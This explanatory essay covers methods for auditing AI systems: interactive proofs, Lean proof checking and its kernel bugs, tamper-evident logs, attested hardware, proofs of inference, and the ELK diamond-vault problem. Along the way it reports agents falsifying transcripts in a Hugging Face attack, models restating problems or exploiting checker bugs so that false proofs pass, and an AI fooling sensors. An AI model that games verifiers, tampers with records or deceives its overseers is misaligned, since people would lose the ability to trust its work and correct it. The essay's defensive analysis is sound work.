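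If each round uses a fresh random list, a wrong product has at most a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of passing twenty rounds, or less than one in a million. For grids with 10,000 rows, twenty rounds take about 6 billion multiplications, while repeating the work by the schoolbook method takes a trillion.

The check works no matter who produced C or why, but it depends on the auditor's random numbers. A computer that could predict that r would be (1, 0) could put any values in the second column of C without being detected. The source of randomness is therefore part of the substrate, and the auditee must not be able to predict or influence it.

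### Questioning a stronger system

In an interactive proof, introduced in 1985, a limited checker called the verifier questions a powerful, untrusted prover. Suppose a colour-blind auditor has two balls that look identical to her, and a colleague claims that one is red and the other green. She hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the colleague can always answer correctly. If they don't, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers can therefore convince her that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference.

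Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, define the two properties that a verifier needs:

- **Completeness.** An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a correct answer.
- **Soundness.** No prover can convince the verifier of a wrong answer, except with some small probability s. This holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power and knows how the verifier works.

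Adi Shamir proved that any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof. A strong enough prover could therefore convince a weak verifier that no permitted input makes a ReLU network give a forbidden output. But the prover might need an impossible amount of computing power, so researchers study "doubly-efficient" proofs, in which the honest prover's work is feasible too.

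A verifier can do even more with two provers, because it can compare their answers, as a detective does after questioning two suspects separately. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes how this lets a verifier check exponentially long computations in polynomial time. The two provers could be copies of one model, since the proof remains sound even if they agree on a strategy beforehand. But they must not communicate during the questioning. That may be hard to guarantee with AI agents, because OpenAI had also meant to separate the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

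Amit and colleagues propose training models to prove their individual answers. People write the verifier by hand and prove that it is sound, and the model learns to satisfy it. They tested this on a small task, finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. For 84 and 30, the model should answer 6 and give −1 and 3 as proof. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that (−1 × 84) + (3 × 30) = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide that sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. In the best version, the verifier accepted about 96% of the model's answers.

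An ordinary test score of 96% would not show users which answers were wrong. With the verifier, they can trust each answer it accepts and discard the rest. Developers can train such a model by rewarding it whenever the verifier accepts its proof, and Amit and colleagues note that a version of this method has since been widely adopted.

The guarantee weakens if the verifier is a trained model. In an experiment in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the correct answers to 198 hard science questions and instructions to defend wrong ones. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned it for up to twelve rounds. Haiku accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers, and 9.1% when Sonnet also knew that its questioner was a smaller model. Extra rounds of questioning would not necessarily halve the error each time, as extra rounds of Freivalds' check do, because the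 same argument may fool the same model again. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) sets completeness and soundness as conditions for trained verifiers too, but training a model to be sound does not prove that it is.

### Claims that depend on people or databases

Classical interactive proofs cover calculations that can be defined completely, but an audit often depends on outside facts, such as whether a clerk recognises a signature. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) call the source of such facts an oracle, meaning that the verifier can ask it questions but cannot see how it works. They want the verifier to check a long calculation while asking the oracle very few questions.

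Debate, an earlier approach, has two AI models argue against each other before a human judge. Chen and colleagues object that it needs two equally capable models, one of them truthful. They use a single prover instead, but an earlier result shows that this cannot work for every calculation. If the conclusion depends on every answer the oracle gives, the verifier has to check them all.

A small checker can verify a conclusion by spot-checking the answers behind it if the conclusion is robust, meaning that it would stay the same if a small share of those answers changed. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 invoices and draws a conclusion that would hold even if it misreported up to 1% of them. To make a false conclusion look true, the agent would have to misreport more than 1,000 invoices. An auditor who checked 500 invoices at random would have less than a 1% chance of missing all the misreported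 ones. The method also requires the agent to commit to its answers in advance and prove that it did the rest of the calculation correctly.

This method suits a claim such as "about 2% of payments had no receipt", but not "no payment went to a fraudster", which a single case would make false. Many of the most important questions in an AI audit are of the second kind. The method also assumes the oracle's answers are true, so it offers no protection against a forgery that fools every clerk. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) applies a related technique to testing AI models, with the verifier reading only part of the data.

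### Machine-checked proofs

Proof checkers divide the work in a similar way. Lean, one of the most widely used, is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. It expands each proof until every step is explicit, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules of logic. The kernel is not a trained model, and it applies the same rules whether a mathematician or an AI wrote the proof.

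Until recently, writing proofs in this form was very slow. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took a year to repair. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard began leading an effort to put the proof into Lean in 2024, and people expected it to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents completed this task in 11 days in August 2026. They wrote 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Lean's main library contains.

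Buzzard holds a five-year grant to do the same work. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he says the result adds nothing to mathematics but shows a great deal about what formalisation can now do. The second point matters most to auditors, because the advance was in checking.

Anthropic also had researchers try a smaller project with three personal Claude subscriptions. In three days, their agents produced a Lean proof of Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Proving things about software is a different task, but if its cost falls in the same way, ordinary audits could use such proofs.

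Proof checkers remove much of the conflict that Ortulanu saw between speed and separate origin. An AI does the slow, creative work of writing a proof, and a program with no training checks it. The system being audited could even write the proof of its own work, because the checker checks every step regardless of who wrote it. For claims that people can state formally, this progress has weakened Ortulanu's argument, as he allowed it might.

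### Who checks the statement?

The specification gap is the difference between the property a proof establishes and the property people care about. A kernel can confirm that a proof supports a statement, but people still have to decide whether it is the right statement. This was easy for Fermat's Last Theorem because the statement in Lean's library is one line long and uses only basic arithmetic. Anthropic used a tool called comparator to confirm that the proof's final statement matched the library's. Nobody had to read the 29,500 intermediate theorems to trust the conclusion.

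Checking the formal statement took more work for the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the first half of the problem, that the theory is mathematically sound. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five physicists then examined whether the Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponded to the original problem. They approved it about two weeks after the announcement, and said they did not claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page written proof. They could vouch for the result without following the whole argument, but they needed to know enough physics to judge whether the statement matched the problem.

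An AI that writes both the statement and the proof can make its own job easier. Jones (2026) warns in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* that models sometimes restate a problem in a simpler form and prove that, without showing that the two versions are equivalent. This is a case of Ortulanu's task contraction in which the proof itself is valid. Comparator can prevent this only if someone independent has already written the correct statement.

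The risk grows when AI agents translate a whole body of knowledge. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's agents turned the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of Lean. Axiom hopes that other agents will build on the result. In such a library, thousands of definitions and statements have to mean what mathematicians intended. A faulty definition may produce no contradiction, and later proofs can rely on it.

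The invoice company faces a simpler version of the problem. It might want a proof that its payment software never pays without a matching delivery receipt. Software that pays twice on the same receipt would meet that requirement. The company could add that each receipt can justify only one payment, but then the software might refuse a legitimate second instalment. Each correction requires someone to think of a case that the last version missed.

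*Who Watches the Watchers* (2026) describes this kind of omission in lean-zip, a file compression library with proofs in Lean. Automated testing found a fault that could make the program fail on a malicious file, in a part that had no specification for such input. It also found a memory error in the supporting software that runs compiled Lean programs, but no errors in the code that the proofs covered. Conventional testing therefore complements proof, because it may reveal behaviour that nobody thought to specify.

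### When the checker is wrong

Kernels have bugs too. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two that could have allowed a malicious proof to establish anything, even a contradiction. Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), this bug did not affect people who checked untrusted proofs with comparator, as the developers recommend.

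The other bug did get past comparator. It came to light through an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Ramana Kumar published on July 25 and Lean accepted. The conjecture, a famous unsolved problem at the time, is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explains that the kernel had failed to check part of an unusual kind of definition. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a clear report of the bug on July 28.

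Nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey had written independently in another programming language, did make the check that the kernel was missing. But the version from a week earlier had an unrelated bug, and the false proof exploited both bugs. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developers had adapted that part of the kernel's code. Lean4lean is an example of common-cause failure, while nanoda's failure shows that a person or an AI system can also combine separate bugs to get a false proof past both checkers. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

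De Moura still considers independent checkers worthwhile, because an attacker needs a different bug in each one. This is fair if auditors keep all the checkers up to date. But the usual redundancy calculations assume that failures happen by chance, and a prover that searches for weaknesses could find a combination of bugs that an honest proof would almost never trigger. Rewarding a model whenever a checker accepts its work encourages it to search for these weaknesses.

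Errors can also occur outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof that Lean appeared to approve because of a fault in how it handled text. The kernel's logic was sound, but users could see a tick beside a false result. The trusted base therefore includes the software that reports the verdict, as well as the compiler and hardware beneath the kernel.

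Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found bugs like Lean's in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. Such bugs are a serious concern for anyone checking proofs from an untrusted AI, but they are easier to deal with than the blind spots of an AI judge, because developers can reproduce a bug, correct the rule and recheck every old proof with the repaired kernel.

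### Could an AI system be provably safe?

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose that powerful AI, and the hardware it runs on, should have to come with proofs that they meet requirements set by people. They argue that this is the only route to guaranteed control of very capable AI. Because a neural network's weights are very hard to reason about directly, they suggest using AI to extract the methods a network has learned and rewrite them as ordinary code.

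Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, generalized the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach needs a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) replies that proofs are about symbols, and that models of the physical world are too rough to support strong guarantees. To prove that a DNA synthesis machine can never make anything harmful, for example, someone would need a reliable model of how every possible sequence affects the human body. Dickson adds that a guarantee about a physical machine requires people to inspect it repeatedly, because it may not match the design in the proof. He doubts that AI will improve models of the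 physical world enough to help in time.

The proofs of 2026 show that AI can greatly reduce the work of writing proofs, but proving Fermat's Last Theorem requires no model of the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that any guarantee about an AI system depends on such a model. They argue that the model can include uncertainty, so that the verifier proves an upper limit on the probability of harm. This is more realistic than demanding certainty, but the limit will be wrong if the model leaves out an important way of causing harm.

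Honesty is harder still, because nobody has a formal definition of it that fits a language model. A rule against false statements would require a definition of truth for ordinary sentences about the world, and it would still permit a misleading account made entirely of true sentences. METR, for example, objected to what GPT-5.6 Sol's description of the malicious code change left unclear.

Omohundro has defended a narrower goal in response to such objections. He wants people to build software, cryptography and hardware that certain kinds of attacker provably cannot break, and to let an untrusted AI propose designs only if it supplies proofs that trusted systems can check. He does not expect to prove that something like a human brain will always act safely. An auditor of the invoice agent could likewise demand proofs about the payment software and access controls without trying to prove anything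 about the agent's intentions.

Critics answer that a hostile AI could avoid the protected systems and build its own infrastructure out of sight. Omohundro concedes that this could be a huge problem. He envisions a future in which every AI must operate within a single proven infrastructure, and he thinks the period before that exists is the most dangerous.

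## Can records be put beyond the reach of the system?

An auditor needs records to see what the invoice agent did with the payment software last year, because proofs about the software would not show this. The agent, its operator or its hosting company may be able to change those records. Ghanem and Al-Bander rank records by who could still falsify them unnoticed. They place cryptographic proof on the same level as attested hardware, but the table separates the two because they depend on different things.

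| Record | Who could still falsify it unnoticed |
|---|---|
| The agent's own account | The agent, as well as anyone who controls its computers |
| The provider's ordinary logs | The operator, the provider or the hosting company |
| Signed and chained logs with an outside witness | A provider that invents entries before the witness receives anything |
| Records from attested hardware | Someone who breaks into the hardware or obtains its signing keys |
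| Cryptographic proof that a model produced an output | Someone who breaks the cryptography or exploits a bug in the checker |

Ordinary logs are more reliable than the agent's own account only if the agent cannot alter them, and some agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified their transcripts. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, from December 2027 at the earliest. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the Act does not require those logs to reveal tampering.

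### Chained and witnessed logs

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint is calculated from the new entry and the previous fingerprint, so it depends on every entry so far.

Suppose a log contains payments of £120, £450 and £300. As a toy hash function, multiply the previous fingerprint by 31, add the new payment and keep the last three digits. The chain starts from 1. Someone later changes the second payment to £950:

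| Entry | Original payment | Fingerprint | Payment after tampering | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £120 | 151 | £120 | 151 |
| 2 | £450 | 131 | £950 | 631 |
| 3 | £300 | 361 | £300 | 861 |

The last fingerprint changes from 361 to 861, although the third payment is the same. An auditor who had noted down 361 would notice the change, but one who saw only the altered log would find nothing wrong, because whoever controls a log can recalculate all its fingerprints. The chain therefore protects the log only if an outsider holds a recent fingerprint.

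The toy function is also too weak, because changing the third payment to £800 would bring the last fingerprint back to 361. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a match with a real hash function such as SHA-256.

Large logs often use a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one fingerprint, the root, remains. A provider can then prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries by supplying about 20 fingerprints. Outside witnesses keep the roots and check that each new version of the log only adds to the last. If they compare roots, the provider cannot show different histories to different people without being detected. Web browsers already use public logs of this kind to watch the companies that issue security certificates for websites.

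A provider that sends a root to the witness once a day has up to a day to rewrite the newest entries. The witness also cannot detect an entry that was false from the start.

Ghanem and Al-Bander modelled the invoice audit with grade 1 for all three kinds of independence, then raised each grade to 3 separately. Only better evidence improved the worst-case chance of detection, by 17.4 percentage points. This result follows from their assumption that two of the four faults leave no usable trace in ordinary logs. When they added a fifth fault, in which a provider invents records before committing to them, the worst-case chance fell to zero for every audit without attested records.

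### Records from attested hardware

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps out the operator's other software. When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the code inside and signs the hash with a key that never leaves the chip, producing a signed statement called an attestation. An outsider can compare the hash with that of the published code and check the signature against the chip maker's public key. If the attested code creates its own key for signing logs, the outsider can tell which records came from that code.

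Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use an enclave to test a model when its developer and the auditor do not trust each other. The developer submits the encrypted model and the auditor submits the encrypted test questions and scoring code, and neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score, with an attestation linking it to the exact model, questions and code. Later, an enclave can attest that a reply to a customer came from the model that received that score.

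The prototype ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Amazon's cloud. It answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarisation and toxic conversations.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | Graphics processor (GPU), uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
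| Accuracy on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU. By the paper's prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 21.7, but that is the ratio for an ordinary processor. Most of the extra cost comes from not using a GPU, since the enclave itself only roughly doubles the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as five times with GPUs that support enclaves.

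*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) puts the auditor inside the enclave instead of the model under test. A company keeps its data private while an AI auditor reads it and answers an outsider's questions. The auditor can answer only true, false, unsure or error, and the outsider can ask only about 40 questions. The outsider can therefore learn at most about 80 bits, too little to reconstruct the data.

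Before the audit starts, the company hashes every file, and these hashes form the beginning of a chain. If qᵢ is the auditor's request and aᵢ is the company's response, each step adds:

Hᵢ = hash(Hᵢ₋₁, qᵢ, aᵢ)

Both sides sign the chain as it grows. If the company changes a file during the audit, the file's hash no longer matches and the audit stops. Before the audit, the company could still plant instructions in its files that tell the auditor to approve everything. Rowstron accepts that this might work, but it would leave signed evidence. That evidence deters the company only if someone is likely to look at it later.

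Rowstron tried the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the AI model. The prototype's processor did not support enclaves, so Rowstron emulated one. The model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, ran remotely, outside the emulated enclave. The trial therefore tested the auditing method more than the hardware protection.

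### What attested hardware still depends on

Anyone who relies on an attestation has to trust the chip maker, which controls the design and the root keys. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, Amazon both supplied the enclave technology and hosted the machine. They suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. But this increases the risk of leaking the model and test questions, since breaking any one enclave is enough to expose them.

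Researchers with physical access to machines have defeated enclave protections, and chipmakers including Intel and AMD have replied that their products are not designed to resist such attacks. That limit is reasonable for a bank renting space from a large cloud company. It is less reassuring for an audit of an AI developer that owns the data centre, because the party with the most to gain from false records also has physical access to the machines. Rival states would have even less reason to trust each other's data centres.

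An attestation also identifies the machine's firmware, so auditors can reject machines with known faults. This does not protect them from unknown faults, and it leaves doubt about records that a machine signed before anyone discovered its fault.

Enclaves offer better protection against the agent itself. An invoice agent cannot attach equipment to a circuit board unless it controls a robot or has a technician's help. Attested hardware could therefore be a large improvement over ordinary logs for an auditor who trusts the data centre but not the agent.

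### Proofs that a model produced an output

Cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the machine. Users of commercial AI services have some reason to want this. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues tested 31 services offering Llama models and found that the output of 11 was statistically incompatible with the official weights. Such differences could come from deliberate substitution, compression to save money, or bugs.

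To use these proofs, a provider first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, called a commitment. It then proves that applying those weights to the customer's prompt gives the reply. As in Freivalds' check of a matrix product, the verifier uses random tests instead of repeating the calculation. The provider expresses the calculation as polynomials, and the verifier tests them at random points, where a wrong calculation almost certainly gives a wrong value. The provider derives these points by hashing its own earlier messages, so nobody has to send it questions.

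This used to be extremely slow. In 2024, a system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). Two systems released in November 2026 are much faster. One is FlashProve, from Anthropic and academic and industry partners. Help Net Security reports its costs in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Solberg presents the other in *Sable* (2026).

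| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | 32 billion parameters |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Computing time compared with running the model | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
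| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two systems used different GPUs and measured the extra computing time against different software, so the comparison is rough, but the progress is clear. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model as FlashProve. FlashProve would need about nine seconds. Sable's proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, which an auditor could easily afford for a sample of important decisions.

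FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge, but each Sable proof leaks a little about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve needs a new commitment after about 16 million requests, a limit that a follow-up, *FlashProve-Next* (2026), is meant to remove.

Both systems prove the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary GPU arithmetic can give slightly different results each time. This version does not always behave like the original. Sable's whole-number model and the original agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's whole-number model at every position. For the proofs to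 cover what customers receive, a provider would have to serve the whole-number version instead of the original, and auditors would have to test that version.

The checker's code also has to be correct. FlashProve has a fast verifier for everyday use and a slow one with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only what the protocol allows. The two agreed on every test, but Anthropic does not promise that its paper, formal protocol and running code all match. Enter.co's *FlashProve* reports that Claude produced the system's improvements, so an auditor of a Claude model would be relying on a tool that Claude helped build. Using the slow verifier would reduce that dependence, because its proof can be checked no matter who wrote the code.

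### Re-running a sample

An auditor who has a trusted copy of the model can instead repeat some of its work. But the results can differ even when no one has tampered with them, because GPUs round numbers, and adding rounded numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, researchers gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most likely next token, and got 80 different replies.

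The method allows for this. A language model normally gives each possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise to the scores before choosing the highest. If the provider and auditor agree on the seed that generates the noise, the auditor can work out which token the model should have chosen. When the provider is honest, over 98% of tokens match exactly. When a token doesn't match, the auditor measures how far its score fell below the expected token's score, and averages this gap over many tokens.

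The method detected heavy compression of a model almost perfectly within 300 tokens, at no extra cost to the provider. Smaller changes were harder to detect. With one model, differences between two types of GPU partly hid a small increase in the randomness of its replies.

The shared seed also prevents a trick that works against some other checks, in which a provider writes any text it likes, runs it through the right model and hands over the resulting internal values. Those values would be genuine, even though the model had not generated the text.

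*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to check samples without giving the auditor a full copy of the model. The provider commits to every intermediate value in a calculation, then reveals only those on randomly chosen paths through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. A single check gives much weaker assurance than a full proof, so the method depends on repeated checks.

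Sampling works best against widespread cheating. Suppose a provider uses a cheaper model for 5% of its requests, and the auditor can always recognise that model's output. The provider has a 0.6% chance of passing 100 random checks. But one forged reply among a million requests would almost certainly go undetected. A company worried about a single fraudulent payment needs evidence for that payment, so full proofs are worthwhile for a few high-value decisions.

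### Accurate records that cover too little

Making a record harder to alter does not make it more complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a survey of web addresses by Joel Hillier's firm, Certisyn, in which 82 readings might have been incomplete. An enclave could have attested even those readings, but an auditor would still have known nothing about whatever they missed.

Hillier also found 298 pages whose fingerprints had changed between readings, 294 of which had the same length as before. Even a completely accurate log of page lengths could therefore have missed nearly 99% of the changes.

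Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every important record should include whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what was left out and why. They keep this separate from the grade for tampering, because a record's completeness doesn't determine whether it is genuine. If a record has no statement of scope, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the part observed. The rule is sensible, but someone still has to check the statement of scope. For example, if an agent sent price lists to a competitor through an unmonitored connection, a perfectly chained payment log would show no gap.

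Cryptographic proofs have limits of this kind too. Solberg notes that FlashProve checks only one token per request by default, with an option to check the whole reply. Even with that option, a reply that the provider has cut short passes as complete. If the provider cut a warning about a supplier, the misleading answer could still have a valid proof. Sable avoids this by also proving that the model stopped where the reply ends.

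### Accurate records of mistakes

If the invoice agent misreads a date, an enclave will attest the software that misread it, a chained log will preserve the mistake, and a cryptographic proof will confirm which model made it, but none of these will show that the date is wrong. *AI Identity* (2026) similarly argues that none of these methods can establish whether an agent had a legitimate purpose.

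Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of a safety filter that its maker shipped with most of its rules silently failing to load. An attestation would have confirmed that the package was the right one. To find the fault, an auditor would have needed a record of which rules were active while the filter ran, and some idea of which should have been.

Rowstron's trial shows the same problem when the auditor is an AI. When Rowstron paired each set of code with the wrong paper, the auditor correctly answered in all 21 cases that the code did not implement the paper. Three other questions, such as whether the code seemed complete, concerned only the code, so changing the paper should not have affected the answers. But 18 of those 63 answers changed, and a signature on either version would have been valid. Rowstron thinks most of the changes were borderline cases.

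The system reported that the code for one project, StreamBox, seemed complete. Gemini CLI, a second AI tool with full access, found that the source files were empty outlines. Gemini CLI caught this error even though both tools used Google models, but it might still have missed others for the same reasons as the first.

A faithful record at least lets someone else judge the evidence again. In Rowstron's design, though, the auditor's full reasoning goes into a report that only the audited company can decrypt. An outsider who doubts the verdict would need the company's consent, or a court order, to find out how the auditor reached it.

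## Can the physical world and human judgement anchor an audit?

To find out whether the agent misread a date, someone has to compare the invoice with something the agent did not produce, such as the delivery itself or the memory of the clerk who received it. Physical outcomes and human judgement are the main references of this kind.

### Checking a forecast against a storm

A hurricane forecast is among the easiest AI outputs to check, because the storm's actual path is known within days and the model has no influence on it. In October 2026, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's AI model predicted the western Florida Panhandle. The storm came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

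The National Weather Service avoids judging a new model by a single success or failure, but storms are frequent enough to measure a model's average accuracy. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the meteorologist Michael Lowry, gives average errors up to September 6, compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center. DeepMind's model had the most accurate tracks of any public model in the comparison, which excluded European models. It beat the center's official five-day forecasts by as much as 30% and matched the official forecasts on storm strength. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP report, puts the average gain at about a day, with three-day forecasts as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

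This check works even though nobody can explain the model's success. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher, told KJZZ that forecasters are a little uncomfortable not knowing why the model gets the right answer. The same check exposes bad models. The European weather centre's AI model predicted storm strength less accurately than a simple average of past storms would have, and its developers introduced a correction in August.

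The National Hurricane Center is working with Google on the next model, and in 2026 it added DeepMind's model to some of the blends that its forecasters consult. The official forecast is therefore no longer a fully independent comparison for DeepMind's model. The storm's actual path is still independent of Google, and anyone with a satellite picture can see roughly where the storm went.

Even here, average error does not measure how steady a forecast is, and people deciding whether to evacuate need a forecast that is steady as well as accurate. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors, but its forecasts varied widely from one run to the next. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

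Storm strength is also harder to observe than position. Kieu (2026), in *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity*, explains that direct measurements are sparse over the open ocean and satellites cannot scan the full three-dimensional structure of every storm. Developers fill the gaps in the training data with simulations, which have errors of their own. If a model's training and test data shared the same bias, the model could learn that bias and score well as a result.

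### The cost of waiting

Most outcomes take longer to observe than those of a hurricane. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) gave the first patient a dose in a large trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it developed with generative AI. The trial's lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval to take three to four years from the start of the trial, and only if conditions are favourable.

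Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that the trial aims to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres. Patients will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, without knowing which, and doctors will measure how much lung capacity they lose. In an earlier trial with 71 patients, those on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres in 12 weeks, while those on the placebo lost 20.3. The result was encouraging, but the trial was too small and short to settle whether the drug works.

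The delay is tolerable because the drug will be the same molecule at the end of the trial, but the AI that helped design it will probably have changed several times by then. The trial can therefore test the drug reliably, but it will provide only one data point about the AI.

A good anchor arrives quickly, and someone other than the auditee measures it. The auditee's output does not influence it, and waiting for it is not catastrophic.

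| Outcome | When it arrives | Who measures it | Could the AI change it? | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A storm's track | Within days | Weather agencies | No | Small, because forecasters also use other models |
| A drug's effect | After years | Trial doctors who don't know who took the drug | Not once the trial has begun | Patients wait for a treatment that may work |
| A payment to a fraudster | After weeks or months | The bank and the real supplier | Perhaps, if the agent also answers the supplier's complaints | The money is gone |
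| An attack using a weapon that an AI helped to build | Too late | Investigators | Perhaps | Catastrophic |

Ortulanu thinks physical feedback can work as an outside channel wherever measurements arrive quickly enough. One of his examples is checking economic forecasts against actual transactions, but this fails the test of influence. If enough people believe a forecast that a bank will collapse, they may withdraw their money and cause the collapse.

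### The guarded vault

A hurricane model cannot reach the satellites that measure the storm. An agent that acts in the world may be able to change the measurement instead of the outcome. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, set out this problem for the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. (Cotra later investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR.)

In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault by controlling machinery that the owner cannot operate. The owner watches the room through a camera. Part of the AI is a predictor, which works out what the camera would show if a given plan were carried out. The AI tries many plans on the predictor and carries out the one whose video people would like best. A plan that keeps thieves out produces a good video, but so does one that replaces the diamond with a fake or feeds the camera a false picture.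 The AI judges plans only by the video, so it has no reason to prefer the honest plan.

The predictor must in some sense represent the trick, or it could not have predicted the video. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a "reporter", a part of the model that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. But people can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. One is a "direct translator", which puts the predictor's information into human terms, and the other is a "human simulator", which answers with what a person watching the video would believe.

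| What happens | What the owner sees | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI keeps the thief out | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and the AI crudely covers this up | Obvious tampering | No | No |
| The AI swaps it for a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | No | Yes |

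The reporters give different answers only when the fake is perfect, and the owner cannot train them on that case without knowing that the diamond is fake. Labelling mistakes make the problem worse, because the human simulator copies them and scores better than the direct translator.

Christiano and colleagues consider several independent sensors a sensible precaution, since an AI would find it harder to fool all of them at once. But they warn that this may stop working against a sufficiently capable system, and that the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own security system.

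Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers more elaborate versions. The owner could hide some sensors from the AI and show their readings only to the human judges. But the AI might find the sensors, or use what it knows of the owner's habits to guess where they are. A human simulator could then work out what people would conclude from all the readings, including the hidden ones.

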